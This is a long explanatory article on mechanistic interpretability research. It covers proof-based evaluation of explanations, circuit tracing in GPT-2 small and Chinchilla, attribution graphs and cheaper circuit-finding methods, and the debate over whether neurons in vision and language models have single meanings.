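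In this test, a false or vague explanation yields a low guarantee, because the proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out behaves in the most damaging way possible. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the approach as a way to grade any causal account of a network's mechanism for both accuracy and simplicity.

Gross and colleagues tried it on a task they call Max-of-K, in which a network reads $K$ whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. They used $K = 4$ for the main study because its 16.8 million possible inputs were the most they could feasibly check one by one. They trained 151 networks from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92 percent, and later tested 604 more with various values of $K$.

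The network gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so with the inputs 31, 30, 12 and 5, roughly 77 percent goes to the 31 and nearly all the rest to the 30.

From this description they built 102 strategies for proving accuracy, of which four give an idea of the range:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
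|---|---|---|
| Try every input | $2^{47}$, about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention pattern to skip cases | $2^{21}$, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate two parts of the network more cheaply | $2^{21}$, about 2 million | 28.3% |

The second strategy uses very little interpretation. It relies mainly on the way this type of network splits into separate paths, and on a mathematical argument that a network that handles the simpler sequences correctly must also handle related ones. It needs about four million times less computation than trying every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. To reduce the computation further, Gross and colleagues had to use their whole account of the mechanism, and the guaranteed accuracy still dropped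 sharply. The description "it attends to the largest number and copies it" leaves out far more than most readers would guess.

Better mathematics recovered some of the loss. When two quantities depend on the same number, a proof that bounds each separately can allow that number to have two different values at once. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by splitting off an average before taking the worst case. Without this step, the proof in the third row would have guaranteed 34.9 percent instead of 70.2 percent, with roughly the same amount of computation. They also found that among proofs of similar length, guarantees tended to be higher for networks that matched the simplified description more closely, though the relationship was loose.

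The same test gave a clearer result on the group networks. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$ and wrote one proof based on the coset account and another based on their own. The coset proof gave no accuracy guarantee for any network. The proof from their own account guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the 100 and took about a third of the time needed to try every input, but it gave no guarantee for about half of the networks. When they inspected these failures, they found that many of the networks did not fit their description. In some, for instance, the circuit lacked some of the pairs of directions it was supposed to have.

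The verdict calls for some caution because Wu and colleagues wrote the proof for the account they were criticising, and they concede that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. A low guarantee is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, although a high one is strong evidence for it. Wu and colleagues also claim to understand only about half the networks they examined.

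That was the state of understanding twenty months after the first paper, for a network with one hidden layer and 14,400 possible inputs. The extra work did help, since each team found structure that earlier teams had missed. The proofs revealed how much Chughtai's team and Stander's team had missed. Neither team could have learned this from the complete weights and supporting ablations it had.

### Small errors that add up

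There was also an obstacle to the proofs that matters more for large networks. In Max-of-K, the attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices together. One component of the product is about 620 times as strong as the next, so an analyst who computes the full product can discard the other components with little error. But multiplying the full matrices takes a lot of computation, and a shorter proof would simplify each matrix first.

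When Gross and colleagues tried this, the error in each simplified matrix was small, but they could not explain how the errors would combine, so they had to assume the worst. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. In the actual network, the errors mostly do not reinforce one another. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, human-readable reason for this. Whether some networks must lack short explanations altogether is a question for complexity theory.

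*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula for how such errors can build up over the layers of a deeper network. In simplified notation it is

$$\varepsilon_{l} \le K\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta$$

where $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible error after layer $l$, $\delta$ is the new error that the explanation introduces at each layer, and $K$ (no relation to the $K$ in Max-of-K) is the most by which a layer can magnify an existing error. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.01 and $K$ is 2. After ten layers the limit is about 10, and after thirty it is over 10 million.

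These values are only illustrative. If a huge team of analysts halved the unexplained error $\delta$ in every layer, then with $K = 2$ the guarantee would extend just one layer deeper before reaching the same limit. More analyst hours would mostly reduce $\delta$. A mathematical reason for a smaller $K$ would help far more, but finding one would take research on methods.

The same 2026 paper, *Interactions between crosscoder features*, extends the approach to larger models, beginning with TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model that writes simple children's stories. Its 33 million weights are roughly 150 times as many as in the addition network. Previously, people had to write a proof by hand for each model and task. The paper replaces that work with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses a single dictionary of features for many layers at once. A general recipe for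 turning a crosscoder into a proof would in principle apply to any model that has a crosscoder.

In practice, the errors are too large for the recipe to guarantee anything about the whole story-writing model, and it gives a meaningful result only within a single layer of neurons. Much of the difficulty comes from several features affecting the same neuron at once. The proof treats each neuron as if it responded to one dominant feature, but in an ordinary crosscoder that feature accounts for only about 30 percent of the total feature strength at the neuron. Penalising this overlap during training raised the share to 80 percent but made the crosscoder about 20 percent worse at reconstructing the model's activations. With a milder penalty, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron of the second layer preserved 63 percent of the performance recovered by the full reconstruction, compared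 with 10 percent for an ordinary crosscoder.

The trade-off looked similar in a 124-million-weight model from the same family and in the Pythia series of language models, over a thousandfold range of sizes. That is encouraging for the training method but not a proof about any of those models. Depth also remained a problem, because substituting the crosscoder's reconstruction recovered more than 90 percent of performance in the first layer of the story-writing model but only 13 percent in the last.

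Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might estimate how errors typically combine, instead of giving guarantees about the worst case. This would probably make the approach usable on larger networks, but it could no longer rule out a behaviour, because all the errors could still occur together on rare inputs.

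## Tracing single behaviours in language models

Language models are too large for the kind of analysis that Nanda's team carried out on modular addition, so researchers usually pick one behaviour and look for the circuit that produces it. Finding the parts of such a circuit has become much less work since 2022, but working out what those parts compute, and whether they do the same on other inputs, is still slow.

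### Mary, John and GPT-2 small

Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small tends to continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how. They generated similar sentences from 15 templates, and the model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3 percent of 100,000 examples. The average gap between the two scores was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

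They focused on attention heads, the units within an attention layer that copy information from earlier words to the current position. GPT-2 small has 144 of them. Researchers say a head "attends" to the words it copies from most.

To see which heads mattered, Wang and colleagues ran the model on a sentence but replaced one head's output with its output on a version of the sentence containing three unrelated names. They let the replacement reach only one later part of the model at a time, a technique they called path patching. If the gap between the two names' scores shrank, the head had been supplying that part with useful information. They first found the heads that directly affected the final scores, then the heads that fed into those, and so on backwards. This led them to 26 heads in seven groups.

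| Group | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first one and record its position |
| Induction heads | Record the same position, using the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | At the end of the sentence, pass on John's position and name, which steers the name movers away from "John" |
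| Name movers | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Copy the right name if the name movers are switched off |

Put simply, the circuit detects which name occurs twice and outputs the other one.

The team then tested the account by replacing every head outside the circuit with its average activation. The gap between the names kept 87 percent of its size. They also confirmed that each head in the circuit made at least a small difference. The hardest test was completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike whenever the same heads are removed from both. With 26 heads, there are about 67 million combinations to remove, too many to try. The circuit and the model behaved alike when the team removed random combinations or whole groups. But when the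 team picked heads one by one to make the mismatch as large as possible, they found combinations for which the two differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original gap. The heads in these combinations mostly had nothing obvious in common.

A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, reproduced the gap about as well, so the 87 percent is less impressive than it sounds. However, it was easier to show that the smaller circuit was incomplete.

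Wang and colleagues did not know why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, and could only guess that the negative heads make the model's predictions less confident. They also left out the layers of neurons. The model could still do the task when they switched off any one of these layers after the first, but not when they switched off all of them. The circuit explains only the choice between two names. On average, the model gave the right name a probability of 49 percent, and most of the rest went to words other than the two names.

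Wang and colleagues did get a new prediction from the circuit. If the model works by detecting repeated names, repeating Mary's name as well as John's should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John hands something over, and the model then favoured the wrong name 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. An extra mention of John did not cause a similar increase. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these passages without the circuit, and that they do not fully understand how the model processes them.

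Five people wrote the paper, and they lacked time for some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads, so more analyst hours would have improved it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returned to the task four years later, partly because GPT-2 small gets some of these sentences wrong, about a fifth in that paper's run.

### Multiple-choice answers in a much larger model

One worry was that circuit analysis only works on small models. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried it on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, roughly 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. They studied multiple-choice questions with answers labelled A to D. To answer one, a model has to know which answer is right and also output the matching letter. A version of Chinchilla with 7 billion weights could not do the second part.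 It picked the right letter 26 percent of the time, about what guessing would give, compared with 68 percent for the full model.

The existing tools worked well on a model as large as Chinchilla. Lieberum and colleagues found that 32 of its 5,120 attention heads, together with 13 layers of neurons, accounted for 80 percent of the direct effect favouring the right letter. When the researchers inserted the activations of these 45 components from one question while the model was processing another, the model mostly gave the answer to the first question.

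Some attention heads, called "correct letter" heads, attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. Other heads attend to all four letters about equally, or mostly to one particular letter whatever the answer is. The correct letter heads rely on information from earlier heads that attend to the text of the right answer. The study did not examine how the model determines which answer is right.

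Lieberum and colleagues then asked what information the correct letter heads use to find their letter. They could compress this information to three dimensions without worsening the heads' performance on ordinary questions, and they guessed that it represented something like "the Nth item in a list". The heads still worked when the researchers replaced the line breaks with semicolons or removed the introductory sentence. If the guess was right, the heads should also work with other labels. But with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With the labels 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, and Chinchilla itself did poorly.

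The description "the Nth item in a list" was only partly right, because the heads also use information specific to A, B, C and D. The researchers summarised the heads in a few lines of pseudocode and acknowledged that its variable names were only roughly accurate. They expected the missing details to matter for odd inputs, such as answers labelled 1, 2, C and D, but testing only normal questions would have given no reason to doubt the pseudocode.

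Lieberum did most of the experiments himself, so staff did not have to grow in proportion to the 600-fold increase in model size. The team still called the manual work "very labor intensive" and wanted more of it automated. They also observed that the field had become much better at tracing where information flows in a circuit, but had been slower to understand what that information is.

### Attribution graphs

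Attention heads are hard to describe partly because they are large components with many unrelated uses. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), by a team of 27 at Anthropic, presents a method based on much smaller parts. The method builds a more readable substitute for the model and traces how the substitute's features influence one another on a single prompt.

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder takes what goes into a layer of neurons and reproduces what comes out, so its features can stand in for the neurons. "Cross-layer" means that a feature can contribute to the output of every later layer as well as its own. The largest transcoder for the model Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
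2. They replace the model's neurons with these features. In a smaller 18-layer model, this replacement model chose the same next word-piece as the original on about 50 percent of a varied set of prompts.
3. For the one prompt they want to explain, they add correction terms so that the replacement matches the original exactly. They also freeze the attention patterns, which keeps each head attending to the same words as before.
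4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later one. With attention frozen, the contribution of a feature $s$ to a feature $t$ is a simple product:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The contributions to $t$ add up to its total input. This gives a graph whose nodes are features and whose edges are contributions.

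5. A program removes the least influential nodes. This typically cuts their number by a factor of ten and loses about 20 percent of the behaviour the graph explains.
6. A person reads what is left, often hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, labels the features, and groups those that play the same role. The team tried to automate the grouping but found no method that was good enough.

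In one example, the researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph showed several parallel paths. Some features represented the answer's approximate size, around 92, while others determined its last digit, 5, from the final 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. To check this, the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6. The model then output 98 with high confidence, as if it had kept the approximate size and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, since 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model output 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into these numbers.

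Checks like this are necessary because the replacement may produce the right output through a different mechanism from the original model's. When the researchers made the same change to both, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but became less similar over further layers. Errors compound here much as they did in the proofs about small networks.

### What a thousand prompts would cost

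The Anthropic researchers said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They estimated that each prompt took a few hours of human effort, even when it was only tens of words long.

If an analyst needs three hours for each prompt, a thousand prompts take 3,000 hours, or one and a half person-years. At a success rate of one in four, that buys 250 explanations. A thousand explanations would require about 4,000 attempts:

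$$4{,}000 \times 3 \text{ hours} = 12{,}000 \text{ hours} = 6 \text{ person-years}$$

This estimate leaves out the cost of training the transcoder and assumes that a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one. Any large AI company could afford the work. Analyst hours were still scarce, since Anthropic later released its tools publicly, along with graphs it had not yet analysed, and invited others to look for interesting circuits. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, worked together to replicate and extend the method.

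But the thousand explanations would not explain the model as a whole, because each covers a single step of output on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare their corrected replacement to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and diverges from it farther away. An analyst who has explained how the model adds 36 and 59 still has to find out whether it adds 360 and 590 the same way. The explained prompts would also be a biased sample, because they are the ones that suit the method.

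Each explanation would also be incomplete. Because attention is frozen, a graph includes the information a head copies but not why the head attends to one word rather than another. In the GPT-2 example, the graph would omit why the name movers attend to "Mary", which is most of what Wang's team discovered.

Ameisen and colleagues tried to generalise beyond single prompts by studying the connections between features directly, since some of these are the same for every input. Interference made this difficult. Because millions of features share the same space, two that are never active together can still have a strong connection, which has no effect in practice. Many of the strongest connections of a feature for naming games were to features with no clear link to games.

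The researchers found two partial remedies. One was to look only at features active in a narrow domain. This worked well for sums of two numbers below 100, where most of the connections made sense. The other was to give more weight to connections between features that are often active together in ordinary text. This removed much of the clutter, but it makes the result depend heavily on which text the researchers use. A connection that matters only on rare inputs would get almost no weight, so the map is a poor basis for ruling out a behaviour. Six person-years of reading graphs would not produce a better remedy, which would have to come from research on methods.

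### Parts that take over from one another

Self-repair complicates the study of even a single behaviour. When Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers in GPT-2 small, they expected the model to fail, but the gap between the two names' scores fell by only 5 percent because other heads took over. They then examined how the eight most influential of these heads had behaved before the change. Four had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had favoured "John".

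The researchers suspected, without testing it, that this came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

Ablating one head at a time will not find backup heads, however often an analyst repeats it. Heads can instead be ablated in groups, but GPT-2 small has 487,344 possible groups of three heads and Chinchilla has about 22 billion. Wang's team did not have to search through them. They already knew that the three name movers did the same job, which gave them a hypothesis that saved far more work than extra staff could have done.

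Ablation also disturbs the computation it is supposed to measure. Lieberum and colleagues, who suspected that backups had distorted some of their own results, point out that the intervention may cause compensation that plays no part in the model's normal computation. A researcher can avoid this by tracing contributions in an undisturbed run, as attribution graphs do. But this method misses backups that are idle in that run, so an unwanted behaviour may survive the removal of the circuit that was traced.

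### Different mechanisms for nearly the same task

An explanation of how a language model handles one input would be much more useful if it also covered similar inputs, but often it doesn't. Researchers have found models that switch procedures between variations of a task for reasons that seem arbitrary. Quanta Magazine compares language models to someone who checks the weather before brushing their teeth, because they always use a hot pink toothbrush on rainy days.

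An explanation of how a model does one task may not hold for a slightly different one. The heads that contribute much to Chinchilla's answer when the options are labelled A, B, C and D seem to contribute nothing when the labels are 1, 2, 3 and 4, although a person would consider the task the same. Most of the neuron layers that Lieberum and colleagues examined strongly favoured one or two letters, so Chinchilla even relies on partly different components to answer B than to answer D. Similarly, in the modified Mary and John sentences, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which was absent from the sentences Wang's team had analysed.

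Explanations do sometimes carry over to other questions. Chinchilla used largely the same components for artificial questions that required no knowledge, such as which of four options matched a given word. But nobody knew this until they checked. Suppose a question's format involves ten independent choices with two options each, such as whether to put brackets around the labels. That makes 1,024 variants, and checking them all for one task would take an analyst a year and a half at three hours each. Each further choice doubles the number of variants, so ten times as many analysts could cover only three more choices in the same time.

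### Cheaper ways to find a circuit

Finding a circuit's parts became easier in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), from Transluce and Stanford University, question whether researchers need a transcoder or sparse autoencoder. Their circuits of plain neurons were about 100 times smaller when they used each neuron's activation instead of the layer's output, which mixes the activations together. They argue that earlier comparisons, which mostly used the mixed output, had taken the wrong measurement. Most of the field had assumed that circuits of plain neurons would be too large to be useful.

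They also changed how they score each neuron's importance. The usual method needed ten backward passes per example in their setup. A backward pass is a calculation that runs from the output back through the network and estimates the influence of every part at once. Their method, RelP, needs only one pass and gave better results in almost every setting.

They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences that require a singular or plural verb, such as "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does", not "do". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, and without them the preference almost disappeared. This circuit is as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features, but it requires no dictionary training and has no reconstruction error. In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given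 city. They found small sets of neurons that handle the step from city to state, and could change the model's answer by altering them.

The completeness test here is easier than the one Wang's circuit failed, because it removes the whole circuit at once instead of searching for the most damaging combination of parts. Verb agreement is also a simple behaviour with a known right answer. RelP freezes attention when it assigns scores, so, like attribution graphs, it misses how attention patterns are computed.

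Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, do without backward passes altogether. Their method, CircuitLasso, records activations while the model processes many examples and then uses statistics to work out which parts depend on which. For each part, it looks for a small number of earlier parts whose activations predict its own. If $X$ holds the recorded activations and $A$ the strengths of the connections, it minimises

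$$\lVert X - A^{\top}X\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert A\rVert_1$$

The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalises connections so that only the useful ones remain. A larger $\lambda$ gives a smaller circuit. The method allows connections only from earlier parts of the network to later ones.

A leading rival method needs two forward passes and one backward pass through the model for every example, while CircuitLasso needs one forward pass followed by a statistical analysis. When Yin and colleagues compared the methods on 16 artificial networks with known circuits and on the Mary and John task, CircuitLasso was about as accurate and used a fraction of the computation. The team also ran other experiments on models with up to 9 billion weights.

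CircuitLasso could link two components that rise and fall together only because of a third, a weakness that Jonas and Kording's work on the microprocessor makes easy to see. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their equation only approximates the model's nonlinear computation, and they claim to recover which components influence which, not the exact effect of each connection. Researchers would still have to intervene on the model to confirm an important connection. The method also saves less computation as the analysis grows. For sparse autoencoder features, the computation needed to compare two places in the network rises with the square of the dictionary size, so a dictionary ten times as large takes a hundred times as much.

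Both methods mostly save computing time. Someone still has to work out what each neuron responds to before a list of 200 neurons can explain how a model chooses between "does" and "do". Other projects have tried to automate this work.

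## Reading every neuron: from InceptionV1 to Qwen3-32B

Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and several colleagues began labelling neurons by hand years before AI systems could help. They worked on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014, and asked what people would learn by spending thousands of hours tracing every neuron and its connections. Cammarata spent that long on it and ended up pessimistic. In October 2026 he announced that he and much of the field had misread what they saw, and that people can now understand most neurons in even the largest language models. This is the strongest recent evidence that closer study works, although other researchers dispute how much it changes.

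### InceptionV1 by hand

To label a neuron in an image network, an analyst looks for what the pictures that activate it most have in common, then traces its connections to see which earlier neurons feed it. This worked better than the researchers had expected. They could see how InceptionV1 builds a circle detector out of curve detectors, a dog's head out of eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and a car out of wheels and windows.

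*Curve Detectors* is about one family of these neurons, each of which responds to curved lines at a particular angle. Researchers disagreed at the time about whether neurons correspond to meaningful properties of an image at all, and curves were a simple case for making progress on that question. If every neuron had a meaning and the connections made sense, people could hope to reverse-engineer the whole network, but the article acknowledges that some neurons did not seem to have a meaning.

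Even the account of curves was incomplete. Critics objected that it recovered only about half of the loss, meaning that a substitute built from the explanation would undo only about half of the damage caused by removing the real neurons. The family of curve detectors also had gaps. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1 and found additional detectors that filled some of these gaps. They were patterns across several neurons, so nobody could have found them by looking at neurons one at a time.

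Other neurons seemed to make no sense. The most famous, 4e:55, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Elsewhere, a car feature appeared to spread into a set of neurons for dogs, as though the network had limited space and the feature was stored where it would interfere little. Almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. These examples helped persuade researchers that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah's remark that much of a neural network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

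Newer networks did not seem any easier to read. In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed people images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, and asked which of two new images would activate it more. They collected over 130,000 responses covering nine models. None of the models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), although several were far larger and more accurate. The researchers used this large human effort to measure how readable the units were, and did not ask participants to find better explanations.

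### GPT-4 labels GPT-2 XL

In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4, its best language model at the time, to do the analyst's job. The project, which Cammarata had started, covered all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, and treated each one the same way.

1. GPT-4 reads passages of text together with the neuron's activation at each word, and writes a short explanation, such as "words for colours".
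2. GPT-4 then sees passages without the activations and uses the explanation to guess what they are.
3. A program measures the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

Suppose a neuron's activations on the five words "we saw the red kite" are 0, 0, 0, 8 and 1. Given only the explanation that the neuron responds to colours, GPT-4 predicts 0, 0, 0, 9 and 0, which scores 0.99. Now suppose the neuron also responds strongly to birds, so its activation on "kite" is 8 instead of 1. The same predictions now score only 0.61. The explanation is still true, but it leaves out half of what the neuron responds to.

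OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3 percent of the total, with explanations that scored at least 0.8. Most of these neurons were not very interesting. By the project's most generous measure, 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and scores were worse for larger models.

At ten minutes a neuron, the same work would have taken a person about 26 years, so the project had plenty of labour. It was limited partly by the quality of that labour, because GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than humans did. Explanations scored higher when OpenAI used a more capable model to write them, or asked GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise. But OpenAI suspected that some neurons couldn't be described briefly, because they represented many concepts or a concept that people have no word for.

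A few months later, Anthropic (2023) drew the stronger conclusion that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". Its researchers had graded the neurons of a small one-layer language model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. Much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders.

### A V shape instead of a cat and a car

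Cammarata now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup. On 15 October 2026, he returned to the old examples in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had opened the familiar grid of images for neuron 4e:55 and, for the first time, spent a few seconds wondering what single thing they might all show. The pointed face of a cat and the front of a car seen at an angle both form a V.

This label predicts more than the old one. Thinking of 4e:55 as a neuron for cats and cars gave no reason to expect that it would also respond to the corner of a pool table, the nose of a bullet train and V-shaped flames, as it does. Round shapes push its activation in the opposite direction, and it does not fire for the face of a dobermann or the shell of a snail. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify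 that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. Cammarata counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose or outline common to different objects, and says that to his knowledge no one had noticed them. When he is stuck on a neuron, he asks how he would describe it without listing nouns.

He also withdraws the example of the car hidden among the dogs. If the network were storing the car there, some later neuron would have to read out the combination, and none does. He and Olah found this circuit in 2019. It was the only one of its kind they published, and as far as he knows, nobody else has published another.

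Cammarata attributes the apparent mess in the last layer to problems with InceptionV1's architecture, made worse by weak tools. Researchers have since improved the architecture of image networks to help deep layers learn. When he retrained InceptionV1 with such improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. When the small ones ran short of room, they used broader concepts instead of packing unrelated things together. For example, they had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular cars.

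This is hard to reconcile with the results of Zimmermann and colleagues, who found no benefit from a decade of newer models. Cammarata studied retrained versions of one network, and an expert who has looked at it for thousands of hours may see patterns that a participant comparing a few images would miss. Researchers could test this by running the same kind of experiment on the retrained versions.

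For the remaining cases, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gains new uses close to its existing ones as training continues. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic. When he retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and followed its least readable neurons, they also developed uses close to their existing ones.

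Under superposition, knowing one of a neuron's meanings doesn't help an analyst find the others, and the analyst has to untangle the network first. If recursive generalization is the cause, the meanings are related, and knowing one gives a good idea of where to look for the next. *I Can See Everything*, thezvi's review of the debate, quotes an example in which looking for a related meaning worked. A neuron in a leading language model fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses written in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of random-looking characters. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

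These examples show that several famous cases of polysemanticity had ordinary explanations. They don't rule out superposition, and Cammarata claims only that it is rare enough for researchers to ignore in practice. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

### How many neurons have one meaning

The results for language models attracted the most attention. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata, using current AI tools, examined a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70 percent had one main meaning. OpenAI had found 1.7 percent of the neurons in the same network interpretable. For Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He reports similar results in models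 with up to trillions of weights.

A neuron in a current language model such as Qwen multiplies two numbers that it calculates from its input, a gate $g$ and a second value $u$:

$$a = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}} \times u$$

The fraction is close to $g$ when $g$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $g$ is large and negative. The gate therefore mostly determines whether the neuron responds strongly, and $u$ determines the sign of a strong response. If $g = 3$, the activation is about 5.7 when $u = 2$ and about −5.7 when $u = −2$. If $g = −3$, the activation is only about 0.3 in size for either value of $u$. The neuron then multiplies a fixed pattern by its activation and adds the result to the numbers that later layers read, so a negative activation subtracts the pattern. Cammarata appears to use "pole" to mean one end of this range, either the strongly positive or the strongly negative activations.

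Counting poles makes a network look cleaner than counting neurons does. A neuron whose positive end responds to cooking and whose negative end responds to tax law would count as two clean poles, each with one main role, although most people would call the neuron polysemantic. If 90 percent of poles are clean, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then both are clean in only 81 percent of neurons (0.9 × 0.9).

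The figures from 2023 and 2026 also rest on different measures.

| Year | Network | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL, all neurons | GPT-4's simulation scores at least 0.8 | About 0.3% |
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL, all neurons | The project's most generous measure | 1.7% |
| 2023 | One-layer model | Rater's grade from 0 to 14 | Median of 0 |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL, sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
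| 2026 | Qwen3-32B, neuron poles | One main job | About 90% |

In 2023 a neuron passed if GPT-4 could use a short explanation to reproduce its activations, while in 2026 it passed if the investigators judged that it had one main function. A neuron could easily pass the second test and fail the first, for example if its label names the right subject but doesn't let anyone predict how strongly the neuron responds to each word. thezvi, who is broadly impressed by the work, also warns that the 1.7 and 90 percent figures are not directly comparable.

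With a sample of 500 neurons, chance alone would move the 70 percent by about four points either way. The choice of what counts as one job, which Cammarata discusses at length, could move it much further. Analysts find more side meanings when they include more weak activations. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Sometimes the extra meaning is an artifact of the tool. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs until researchers noticed that it often fired when the next word was going to be "boat". Their tool did not show this because it analyzed only earlier words. Cammarata does not think a single score is very important and had taken it out of a draft, but early readers wanted at least a rough number.

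Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who reverse-engineered the modular addition network, thinks the definition is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. One of Cammarata's neurons tracks a sense of righteousness when a cheap purchase turns out to work better than an expensive one. That may be exactly what the network represents, but with a description that long, an analyst can make many mixed collections of text sound like one idea.

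Cammarata answers in the essay that how many meanings a neuron has matters much less than why they share it. He recommends treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, arguing that the network treats them as similar. This is reasonable if the grouping helps an analyst find the meanings. But it doesn't resolve Nanda's complaint, because an analyst who can decide afterwards what counts as similar can hardly be wrong.

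### Testing the descriptions

A better reply is to write the description down and see what it predicts. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, did this for a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so its results do not directly confirm the 90 percent figure.

They first checked how much of a neuron's activity matters. When they ablated the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations each time the model ran, its loss rose by only 2.9 percent. Most of a neuron's influence came from roughly the top and bottom 3 percent of its activations. An analyst who concentrates on strong activations is therefore studying the ones the model mostly relies on, at least on ordinary text.

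They then grouped each neuron's strong activations into "modes", according to which parts of the network caused the activation and which parts used the result. The groups are therefore based on measuring what the network does with the texts, rather than judging whether the texts look alike. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a much rarer mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, which is more cautious than the title of Cammarata's essay.

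Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote a description of each. A second model, given only the description, could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a passage activated the neuron or was random text. It could also use the description to simulate strong activations word by word. When Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron and substituted the simulated activations, they repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion word-pieces.

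These tests are much more demanding than asking whether a label sounds right, and the last one tests predictions about new inputs. But because strong activations are rare, a judge that is right 95 percent of the time can still be wrong about most of the passages it flags. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in a thousand, and the judge has a 5 percent error rate both on passages that strongly activate the neuron and on those that don't. Out of a thousand passages, the judge would flag the one real case and about fifty others, so a person using the description to find text that strongly activates the neuron would be right about one time in fifty.

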